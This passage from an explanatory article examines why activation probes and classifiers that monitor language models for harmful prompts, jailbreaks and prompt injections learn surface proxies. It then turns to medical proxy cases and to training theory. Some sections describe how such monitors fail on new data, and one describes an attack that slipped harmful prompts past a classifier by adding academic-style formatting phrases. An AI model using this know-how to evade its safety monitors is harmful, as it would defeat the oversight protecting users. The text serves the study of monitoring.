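The researchers then trained probes on ordinary prompts from a dataset called Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three other datasets. The probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of the prompts in Dolly, which are all harmless. But they detected at most 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and at most 43.4% of those in AdvBench, and some detected almost none. Probes on larger models did not consistently do better.

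Wang and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which counts words and short phrases without using activations. On familiar data it was right 84% to 100% of the time, and usually more than 95%. The harmful and harmless datasets therefore differed so much in wording that a high score on them is poor evidence of detecting harm, although this doesn't prove that the probes relied on individual words too.

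### Harmless prompts in harmful phrasing

For a more direct test, the researchers had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased these rewrites. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on Alpaca and AdvBench.

| Model | Original test data | Harmless rewrites | Rewrites, rephrased |
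|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The rewrites are harmless, so an accuracy of 24.4% means that the probe flagged 75.6% of them as malicious. Across all the models and datasets in this test, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewrites. Removing the hazard left most verdicts unchanged, although many then changed when only the phrasing was different.

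The probes classified some of the rewrites as harmless, so the harmful content had some influence. The size of that influence is unknown because the researchers did not also rephrase the harmful originals and check whether the probes still caught them. The rewrites were also sometimes odd. The instructions asked GPT-4o for replacements that looked or sounded like the original words, and gave "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. Rephrasing may have made some of these more natural, which could account for part of the recovery.

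Wang and colleagues found further signs of dependence on wording in XSTest's harmless questions, of which the probes flagged 40% to 80%.

### Is the probe at fault, or its training data?

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes inherently learn superficial patterns. They got similar results with other types of classifier, with activations from the first and middle layers, and with models that had not been trained to follow instructions. But all these probes were trained on the same kind of data. If Alpaca contains few harmless prompts phrased like those in AdvBench, "harmful" and "phrased like AdvBench" fit the training labels equally well, just as shape and position did for the stars and moons. Using a different layer can't resolve this ambiguity, but adding some of the harmless rewrites to the training data might. The study doesn't report trying this.

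Format may also contribute to the poor results on new datasets. ForbiddenQuestions, as its name suggests, consists of questions, while Alpaca was made for training models to follow instructions. A probe trained on the two could learn to treat questions as harmful and commands as harmless, and would then miss harmful commands. The sample AdvBench prompt in Fomin (2026), *When Benchmarks Lie*, is a command asking for ways to obtain and use firearms illegally. But the sample from Dolly is a question about hardwood and softwood, and the probes classified most of Dolly as harmless. Replacing Alpaca with Dolly as the harmless training data also made little difference in the rewriting test. Format is therefore unlikely to be the only pattern the probes learned.

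The chat models could evidently recognise harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether a prompt was malicious, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench. The researchers accept that the probes failed to use what the models could recognise. But they did not ask the models about the harmless rewrites, so it is unclear whether the models would have made the same mistake as the probes.

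Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations and found that harmful prompts clustered with their harmless rewrites, which they take as a sign that the representation mainly reflects the prompts' structure. But the plots show only the directions along which the activations vary most, and the models could encode harmfulness in a different direction. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the probes' training data was flawed than that the models don't represent harm.

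### Holding out one dataset at a time

More varied training data should make it harder for a probe to learn the style of a single source. Fomin's benchmark contains about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, 47% of them malicious. It includes requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (which try to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (which hide instructions for the model in material such as an email). Fomin merged two similar datasets, leaving 17, then trained probes on 16 and tested them on the other, repeating this until each dataset had been left out once. For comparison, he used ordinary cross-validation, in which prompts from every dataset appear in both training and testing.

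| Model | AUROC, ordinary cross-validation | AUROC, each dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The probes lost much of their apparent accuracy but were still far better than guessing. Results also varied greatly between datasets. When each dataset was held out in turn, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, although both contain direct requests for harmful content. On InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, the Llama probe caught 98.9% and the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught 0%.

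Six of the 17 datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so a probe that recognised one of these sources could infer the label from the source alone. That can't fully explain why accuracy fell on sources left out of training, because the drop was also large on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. On jayavibhav, a mixed dataset, accuracy was 94.5% when the probe had trained on other prompts from the same source and 69.1% when it had not.

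Holding out a dataset removes its style from the training data, but it may also remove the only examples of a particular kind of attack. A probe can then fail on those attacks without having relied on a proxy. Fomin's probes were 71.1% accurate on AdvBench and HarmBench when he held out one at a time, but only 44.6% accurate when he held out both together. Training on one dataset had apparently taught the probes something about harmful requests that helped with the other.

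Part of the gap may also arise because the held-out AUROC pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and those scores may be on different scales. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some mixed datasets to 0.73 for another. Probes in ordinary cross-validation all train on nearly the same mixture, so their scores should be easier to compare.

### Features that depend on one dataset

To look for shortcuts inside the probes, Fomin used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many, each meant to stand for one concept. He trained a linear probe on these features and checked whether each feature kept its weight when he removed a dataset from training. If w_j is the weight of feature j in the full probe, and w_j^(−i) is its weight after retraining without dataset i, the feature's retention is

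r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j ).

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, and weights of 1.9, 1.8 and 0.4 when three datasets are removed one at a time. The ratios are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, and the feature's retention is the lowest of these, 0.20. Most of its weight depends on the third dataset. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5.

By this measure, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts in Llama (28%), and 22 of 50 in Gemma (44%). These figures use a threshold of 0.5 and depend heavily on that choice. For Llama, the share is 14% at a threshold of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Among the top 200 features, it is 43% at a threshold of 0.5.

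Low retention also doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is a proxy. Retention measures how much a feature depends on a source, and a source can contribute a real hazard as well as a style. For example, Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to make a model reveal a password, accounted for more of Llama's shortcuts than any other dataset. Even a feature that correctly detected such attempts would lose much of its weight without Mosscap, because it would help classify few of the remaining examples.

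Fomin also trained a classifier to identify the dataset that a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using the autoencoder features and 89.1% using the raw activations, compared with about 5.6% for guessing. The harm probe could therefore have used the source as a proxy, but this result doesn't show that it did. The same limit applies to the finding that networks could identify the hospital from an X-ray.

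Deleting features is a better test of whether a probe uses them. When Fomin removed all 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe, its average AUROC on held-out mixed datasets fell from 0.867 to 0.866. He suggests that other features carrying the same information compensated for the loss. Alternatively, the 14 features may have had little effect on generalisation. The experiment therefore doesn't show that they cause the gap, and Fomin doesn't claim that they do.

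### Seven remedies that did not close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard ways of making a classifier depend less on its training sources. The table shows how each one changed the overall result on held-out datasets. The last row is for Gemma and the others are for Llama.

| Remedy | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, which penalises activations that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
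| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Setting 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

Detection changed little on average but rose or fell sharply on some datasets. Removing the 16 directions improved detection on a dataset of malicious emails by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions changed the overall result by only 0.02 points on average. Fomin concludes that information about the source partly overlaps with information about harm, so removing one damages the other.

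Some overlap between harm and source is to be expected in this benchmark, even if the model represents harm perfectly. Because 11 of the 17 datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, knowing whether a prompt is harmful helps to identify its dataset. A method that removes information identifying the dataset will therefore tend to remove information about harm too. The failed remedies don't show that harm and source are inseparable in the model, and Fomin notes that he did not try all the possible settings. A fairer test would use datasets that each contain closely matched harmful and harmless prompts.

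### Asking the model to classify the prompt

Another approach is to change the activations that the probe receives. Wang and colleagues had found that models recognised harmful prompts well when asked directly. In *Prompted to Discriminate* (October 2026), David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message and took the activations at the end of that instruction. In one version, they told the model to begin its response by classifying the input as "malicious" or "benign". A second version was the same but used the unexplained labels "A" and "B". In a third, they told the model to read the message carefully and answer completely.

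The researchers trained a new linear probe for each version and tested it on held-out datasets, nine of which contained malicious prompts. The table shows the average change in points compared with no added instruction. The recall figures use a threshold that allows false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts.

| Measure and model | Read carefully | Classify as A or B | Classify as malicious or benign |
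|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.4 | +3.6 | +3.8 |
| AUROC, Qwen3.5 9B | +0.8 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| AUROC, Gemma 4 12B | +0.6 | +2.7 | +3.2 |
| Recall, Llama 3.1 8B | −9.1 | −8.4 | +19.6 |
| Recall, Qwen3.5 9B | +4.7 | +4.2 | +4.5 |
| Recall, Gemma 4 12B | +17.3 | +17.6 | +24.2 |

In Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels improved the ranking of prompts about as much as the real ones, so alarming words in the instruction can't explain most of that gain. The real labels did help at the strict threshold, where a deployed monitor would normally operate. Qwen's probes were already good without an instruction, which left less room for improvement.

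The chat model's weights never changed, so the gain suggests that part of the poor transfer came from where and how the probe took its activations. It doesn't show that the improved probe detects harm. Although the instruction was free of meaning, the probe still learned from prompts labelled malicious or benign, which also differed in style. David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness, and they point out that the instruction might make any property of a prompt easier to classify. Testing it on a property unrelated to safety, such as the type of task, would help to settle this.

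Asking for a classification was not always enough to raise the AUROC either. An instruction to classify the prompt by length, an unrelated criterion, raised it by 3.1 points in Gemma but lowered it by 1.6 points in Llama.

For each malicious source, the researchers also computed the direction in Gemma from the average harmless activation to the average malicious one. Without an added instruction, these directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.18 (1 would mean identical directions). With a classification instruction, the similarity rose to 0.90. When a direction computed from the other sources was used to rank prompts from a held-out source, its AUROC also rose, from 0.74 to about 0.93. But this happened with any added text, even an irrelevant fact about the ocean, so it can't explain why classification helped more than the other instructions.

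The study also shows how a probe can have a low detection rate even when the activations contain the relevant information. With no added instruction, the Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.81 on HarmBench, where Fomin's similar probe caught only 42.8% of prompts. A probe can rank most harmful prompts above most harmless ones and still miss many of them because its threshold is wrong for the new dataset. Wang and colleagues reported only accuracy for their new datasets, so some of the near-zero detection rates may be partly due to badly placed thresholds.

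### Comparisons with text classifiers

A probe that loses accuracy on new data may still be better than the alternatives. With the threshold set to flag 3% of harmless prompts, Fomin's held-out Llama probe caught 60.4% of the injections hidden in emails and other documents, while Llama Guard 3 caught 27.4%. Llama Guard, which was designed to detect direct requests for harmful content, caught 97.4% of those, while the probe caught 63.9%.

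Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Safety From Within* that their detector generalised better to unseen benchmarks than leading open guard models. The detector combines selected neurons from several layers instead of relying on the last layer. This result is evidence against the idea that activation-based detectors generally fail, but the detector could still be using shortcuts that those benchmarks share.

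In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues tested how well probes detect high-stakes conversations in unfamiliar data. David and Fomin report that the probes caught 43% of these conversations, with false alarms on 1% of the others. The best language-model monitor caught about 55% but needed roughly a million times as much computation.

### A probe for cyberattacks in Gemini

Google DeepMind has deployed probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues describe the research behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they trained on "hard negatives", which are harmless prompts that closely resemble attacks. One example asks how the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax exploited a software vulnerability.

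The table compares the error rates of a simple linear probe, the probe the researchers selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text classifier.

| Test data | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short hard negatives, flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks, missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
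| Attacks in very long prompts, missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns, missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe failed almost completely on very long prompts, mostly because it averages its score over all tokens, so a short harmful request barely changes the result. If 100 tokens score +10 and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is about −0.999. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average in each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It was trained only on shorter prompts but still caught 97% of the attacks in long ones. The linear probe's failure on this new kind of data therefore doesn't show that it had learned a proxy.

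The results on the hard negatives are the best evidence that the selected probe detects more than the topic of cybersecurity. It flagged 6.7% of the hard negatives and 91.4% of the short attacks, although the two groups share much of their vocabulary. However, the texts were not matched pairs, and the probe had trained on other hard negatives of the same general kind. It might do worse on kinds of harmless look-alikes that were missing from its training data.

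The stories test the opposite case, in which the hazard remains without the usual wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a narrative, and an automated check confirmed that the model's response was still harmful. The selected probe missed 42.5% of these prompts, about five times its miss rate for direct attacks. This suggests the probe relies partly on how attackers usually phrase their requests. Some of the increase may be because the stories are harder to classify, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's miss rate also more than doubled.

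A language model can correct some of these errors. Kramár and colleagues had the probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than either alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use systems that start with a probe in this way, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026).

### Locating harm within a conversation

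*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) describes a probe for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. The probe updates its score after every token and keeps a memory of what came before. The researchers divided long conversations between users and AI agents into chunks, such as a single request or action, and another language model labelled each chunk. The training data contained more than a million of these chunks.

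With a threshold chosen to flag about 5% of harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test set. Kimi K3, a much larger language model that classified the text, caught 72.7% at the equivalent setting. The probe also flagged more harmless chunks (10.8% compared with 7.2%), so part of the difference comes from the probe flagging text more readily. The same automated process produced the training and test labels, so the probe may also have learned some of that process's mistakes.

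Labelling each chunk of a conversation, rather than the conversation as a whole, had a large effect on what the probe learned. Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical probes on the two kinds of label. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.0. In one comparison, the probe trained on conversation labels was slightly better than the one trained on chunk labels at identifying harmful conversations (0.958 versus 0.947), but much worse at picking out the harmful requests (0.641 versus 0.900). A probe trained only on whether a conversation contains harm can use anything that tends to accompany harm.

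Chunk labels may not have fully removed this problem. The finished probe flagged 21.0% of the chunks labeled harmless in harmful conversations, but only 0.8% of the chunks in conversations with no harm at all. A harmful context may therefore act as a proxy for harm in the chunk itself. But many of the flagged chunks appeared harmful when the researchers examined them, so label errors explain some of the difference.

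### When synthetic text supplies the proxy

The source of the training data affected the Beam probe too. Alfano and colleagues had generated many of their conversations with an automated attacker. A probe trained only on these scored 0.937 on new conversations of the same kind, but 0.698 on conversations from real use and outside suppliers. Training on a similar amount of data from all the sources raised the second score to 0.836 and barely changed the first. But the 0.836 is for sources the probe was trained on, so it doesn't show how well the probe would transfer to a new source.

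The finished probe also did well on some data from new sources. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. On a set of short cybersecurity prompts, it caught 78.7% of the harmful ones and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones. The coding sessions mainly show that the probe rarely interrupts ordinary work, while the short prompts come closer to testing whether it can distinguish harmful requests from similar harmless ones.

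Developers often turn to synthetic text because they have few real examples of what they want to detect. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this problem with spam and dishonest answers. With one to ten positive examples, training on many negative examples worked better than training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. The extra negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best types of probe by 0.045 for spam emails and 0.055 for dishonesty.

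Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional spam from the few real examples. Doubling the number of examples this way helped about as much as collecting twice as many real ones. Making ten or twenty times as many reduced the probes' performance, especially when there were very few real examples to start from. They suggest that the probes had begun to learn the style of the generated text, and when they read the generated emails, they found that some were very similar. Spam is an easier concept than most kinds of harm, so a harm probe could need quite a different number of real examples.

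A 2024 Anthropic study on the Transformer Circuits Thread found a proxy for harmlessness in its synthetic training data. One feature responded to the formatting of academic publications, which happened to correlate with harmlessness. The researchers added to harmful prompts phrases that strongly activated this feature, such as a request for an abstract of at most 150 words with keywords. The attack worked on both a classifier that used autoencoder features and one that used raw activations.

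## Why does training favour a proxy?

Training usually minimises cross-entropy, a measure of error that is lowest when the model's output equals the probability of the label given everything in the input. If the hazard is clearly visible and determines the label on its own, a proxy doesn't change that probability. But if the hazard is faint or some labels are wrong, even the best possible predictor for the training data uses the proxy, and more data of the same kind won't change that. Shortcuts therefore come partly from the data and partly from how networks learn from it.

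### Where the examples come from

When dangerous and safe examples come from different sources, the source predicts the label. In the pneumonia data that Zech and colleagues studied, the odds of a pneumonia label were more than 40 times as high for an image from Mount Sinai as for one from NIH, and networks could recognise the hospital almost perfectly. For the prompt datasets that contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, the source determines the label.

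The way people find or write examples can have the same effect within a single dataset. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a search engine that returns mostly favourable reviews of famous films, so the word "Titanic" predicts a positive label. They also describe crowd workers who had to write a sentence contradicting a given one and often just negated it, which made "not" a stronger predictor of contradiction than its meaning alone would.

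### Outcomes recorded after treatment

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could identify pneumonia patients whose risk of dying was low enough for them to be treated at home. One system learned the rule that a history of asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that this reflected a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually admitted patients with asthma directly to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

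Some made-up numbers show the problem. Suppose 15% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die at home and 5% die in intensive care, while 10% of other patients die. If every patient with asthma gets intensive care, the records show a death rate of 5% for asthma and 10% for everyone else. A model that learns these rates predicts the records correctly, but it would send home the patients most likely to die there. In the notation of causal inference, it has learned

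P(death | asthma) = 0.05,

while the decision depends on

P(death | asthma, do(send home)) = 0.15.

The "do" means that someone imposes the condition. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with scurvy, distinguishing the health of sailors who happened to eat fruit from the health of all sailors if they had to eat it.

More accurate models did not avoid this problem. On one of the project's datasets, neural networks reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. The researchers still rejected the networks as too risky for patients. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but its users could see the weight on asthma and correct it by hand. They had no similar way to find out what else the networks had learned.

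Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate but still readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the project, and it also rated asthma as protective. It rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective too, and they suspect the same explanation applies. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that explanation was the doctors' informed guess, and the project had not measured it. The doctors also thought that people with asthma might notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner.

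Treatment made a hazard look safe in the asthma case, but it can also reveal a hazard, as a chest drain does on an X-ray. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) examined this effect in the Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals use to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model calculates a risk score from a patient's electronic record every 20 minutes, and its inputs include antibiotics.

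The study covered 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alarms that were correct |
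|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any of those orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians had acted, the model did no better than guessing. Losing the clinicians' orders as a clue does not explain all of the last drop, because an earlier cut-off also leaves less information about the patient. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. More than half of the Epic model's drop might therefore have happened without any reliance on treatment.

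Epic released a redesigned model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 0.80 to 0.90 before clinicians showed signs of suspecting it. A sepsis model can therefore be useful before treatment starts. The study can't show which change caused the improvement, because Epic had also switched to a different type of model and each health system had adjusted it to local data.

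The result of such a test can also depend on which order marks the start of treatment. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that, under one common definition of sepsis, a model's AUROC fell to 0.75 when the researchers ended the evaluation at the first lactate test, but did not fall when they ended it at the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order.

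### Labels that stand in for the hazard

Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so patients with untreated sepsis could not count as cases. The label recorded the clinicians' response as well as the disease. Sepsis labels can also come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians reviewed descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition that many models use as their label. Even a model that predicted the timing of that label perfectly could miss the best time to act.

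Health spending is a more distant substitute for health need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, affecting millions of people. The algorithm predicted what a patient's care would cost, although its purpose was to find the patients with the greatest health needs. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

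Illness usually raises spending, but so does access to care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* explains that unequal access led to less spending on Black patients. If two patients are equally ill but one can see a doctor only half as often, their costs may differ greatly. A model could predict both costs perfectly and still wrongly rank one patient as needing more care.

The proxy here is the label, so removing suspicious features from the input or improving the model's accuracy can't solve the problem. Testing against more spending data wouldn't reveal it either, just as a toxicity filter can pass a test whose labels share its bias against a dialect. Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity by comparing the scores with separate evidence of illness.

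### How a strong proxy gets ahead

Even with correct labels and a visible hazard, a model can learn the proxy first. A small logistic regression shows how. Let the label y be +1 for danger and −1 for safety. The hazard feature h is +1 or −1 and always matches the label. The proxy p is +3 or −3 and has the right sign in 95% of examples. The model computes

score = w_h · h + w_p · p,

and predicts danger if the score is positive. Both weights start at zero.

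Training moves each weight by an average over the examples. For a feature x, an example contributes

y · x · 1 / (1 + exp(y · score)).

The last factor is the example's pull. It is 0.5 when the score is zero and shrinks towards zero as the model classifies the example correctly with growing confidence. With a step size of 1, the first step gives

w_h = 0.5 · 1 = 0.5

w_p = 0.5 · (0.95 · 3 − 0.05 · 3) = 1.35.

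The hazard now contributes 0.5 · 1 = 0.5 to the size of the score, and the proxy contributes 1.35 · 3 = 4.05, about eight times as much. When the two conflict, the proxy outweighs the hazard by 3.55, so the score has the wrong sign. The model therefore misclassifies all of these examples, even though the hazard is the more reliable feature.

The proxy outweighs the hazard because its values are larger. Size counts twice, since training gives a larger feature a larger weight and the model then multiplies that weight by the larger value. If the proxy were ±1, the hazard would contribute 0.5 and the proxy 0.45, and the model would be right on the conflicting examples from the start. At 95% reliability, the proxy contributes more than the hazard after the first step if its values are more than about 5% larger. Features inside a network have no common scale, and a conspicuous object such as a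 chest drain may well produce a stronger signal than a thin layer of air.

The first step also slows learning about the hazard. In the 95% of examples where the features agree, the score is now 4.55 on the correct side, and the pull has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.01. The second step raises the hazard's weight by only 0.06, compared with 0.38 if there were no proxy, and 83% of the 0.06 increase comes from the 5% of examples where the features conflict.

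Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, call this effect gradient starvation. Once a network classifies an example correctly using one feature, that example contributes little to learning any other. To define the effect, let s_i be the strength of feature i in the training data and z_j* the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0,

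meaning that strengthening the first feature leaves the network less responsive to the second. They proved that this happens for two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked. The proof covers a simplified model of very wide networks, trained with cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights.

Pezeshki and colleagues also discuss a thought experiment in which a network studies a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. The network can fit every game in the book by learning to find the arrows. The book contains enough information for it to learn chess, but once it has learned to find the arrows, it learns hardly anything more from the games.

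### When does longer training help?

In the worked example, longer training does correct the mistake. The examples where the features conflict continue to influence training strongly because the model gets them wrong, and they gradually shift weight from the proxy to the hazard.

| After step | Hazard's weight | Proxy's weight | Hazard's contribution | Proxy's contribution | Conflicting examples |
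|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 0.50 | 4.05 | Wrong |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 2.28 | Wrong |
| 23 | 1.87 | 0.61 | 1.87 | 1.84 | Right |
| Without limit | Keeps growing | 0.49 | Keeps growing | 1.47 | Right |

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) mentions a known result that agrees with this. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, a linear network approaches the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Here that boundary uses only the hazard, but the proxy's weight never reaches zero. Reversing the proxy would still move the score by about 2.9, although training has made the hazard's contribution too large for this to change the verdict.

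The correction depends on the 5% of conflicting examples. If the proxy were always right, each step would change the proxy's weight three times as much as the hazard's, and the proxy would contribute nine times as much as the hazard however long training lasted. A penalty on large weights can also prevent the correction. With a penalty of (λ/2)(w_h² + w_p²), the final model gets the conflicting examples wrong if λ is above about 0.033.

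Longer training also can't help if the proxy is the more reliable feature in the data. Suppose the proxy is right 95% of the time, a poor camera makes the hazard feature right only 90% of the time, and the two features err independently. The best contribution from each feature is then the logarithm of the odds that it is right, which is ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.2 for the hazard and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 for the proxy. A fully trained model will follow the proxy when the two conflict, because that gives the fewest errors on the training data.

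In one experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The dataset deliberately mislabels 25% of the images, so a digit's shape matches its label only 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. A normally trained network was right on 23.7% of the test images, compared with 73.0% for one trained without colour. This failure doesn't require gradient starvation, because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did.

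The test on photographs of celebrities is better evidence for an effect of learning itself, because the network had to recognise hair colour, which is usually visible. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. The network was 94.6% accurate on average but only 40.4% accurate in its worst group.

### Simple features and complex ones

A hazard may also be harder to compute than its proxy. Shah and colleagues measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes as well as possible using only that feature. If the feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, the boundary needs one piece. If the classes alternate in seven bands along the feature's range, it needs six.

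Shah and colleagues tested which kind of feature networks learn by making images with a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph of a vehicle in the other. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to determine the label. Four types of network all reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Their accuracy was essentially unchanged when the vehicle was replaced with a random one, but fell to chance when the digit was. One of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone, so the vehicles were not too difficult to learn. The researchers call this preference for the simpler feature simplicity bias.

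Another of their experiments resembles the logistic regression above. One simple feature predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, and several complex seven-band features did so every time. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy on new examples. Networks trained with it relied on it alone and reached only 94% to 95%.

The models were right on 98% to 99.9% of the training examples, so they must have fitted most of the exceptions in a way that did not carry over to new ones. Memorising the exceptions would explain this, and also why the correction in the logistic regression need not happen in a larger network. Once an exception is memorised, it no longer pulls the weights towards the more reliable feature.

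Other work also suggests that networks come to rely on the simple feature early and tend to keep relying on it. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang and Dziugaite, 2023) shows that if a spurious feature has little noise compared with its signal, it can almost completely determine a network's output on most examples early in training. In the experiments of *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024), where digits again served as the simple feature, accuracy on data without the usual correlation did not improve late in training.

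Pezeshki and colleagues found that a small change in the data can determine which features a network uses. In a two-dimensional example, a network ignored one of two useful features when the other was only just enough to separate the classes. Training for longer, using a different optimiser and applying several standard forms of regularisation did not change this. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that one feature could no longer separate the classes, the network used both.

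Simplicity bias favours the simpler feature, which could be the hazard rather than the proxy. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that spurious features in real data tend to be simple. This seems plausible for a refusal sentence that signals a harmless response, since judging the rest of the response takes more work. It is less plausible for the shape of a patient's chest as a sign of the patient's sex.

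### Equal on the test set, different elsewhere

If the proxy in the logistic regression is right in every training example, the data don't determine which feature to use, just as shape and position both fitted the stars and moons. Weights of (1, 0) use only the hazard, and weights of (0, 1) use only the proxy. Both would score 100% on a test set from the same source, but only the first would be right when the features conflict.

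D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. One training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. Whether a model learns the hazard or the proxy then depends on something other than the data, such as simplicity bias or the random starting weights, so underspecification doesn't by itself favour the proxy.

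*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) presents a way to detect underspecification by training several models to perform alike on familiar data but differently on unfamiliar data. The more such models one can train, the further the data are from determining a single solution. The paper also warns that a good result on unfamiliar data doesn't guarantee reliability, because the model may have done well by accident.

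Training a few more models may not reveal the alternatives. All four types of network in the digit-and-vehicle experiment relied on the digit. Shah and colleagues also combined networks trained independently on their datasets, and the combinations still used none of the complex features.

### What adapting to every change would require

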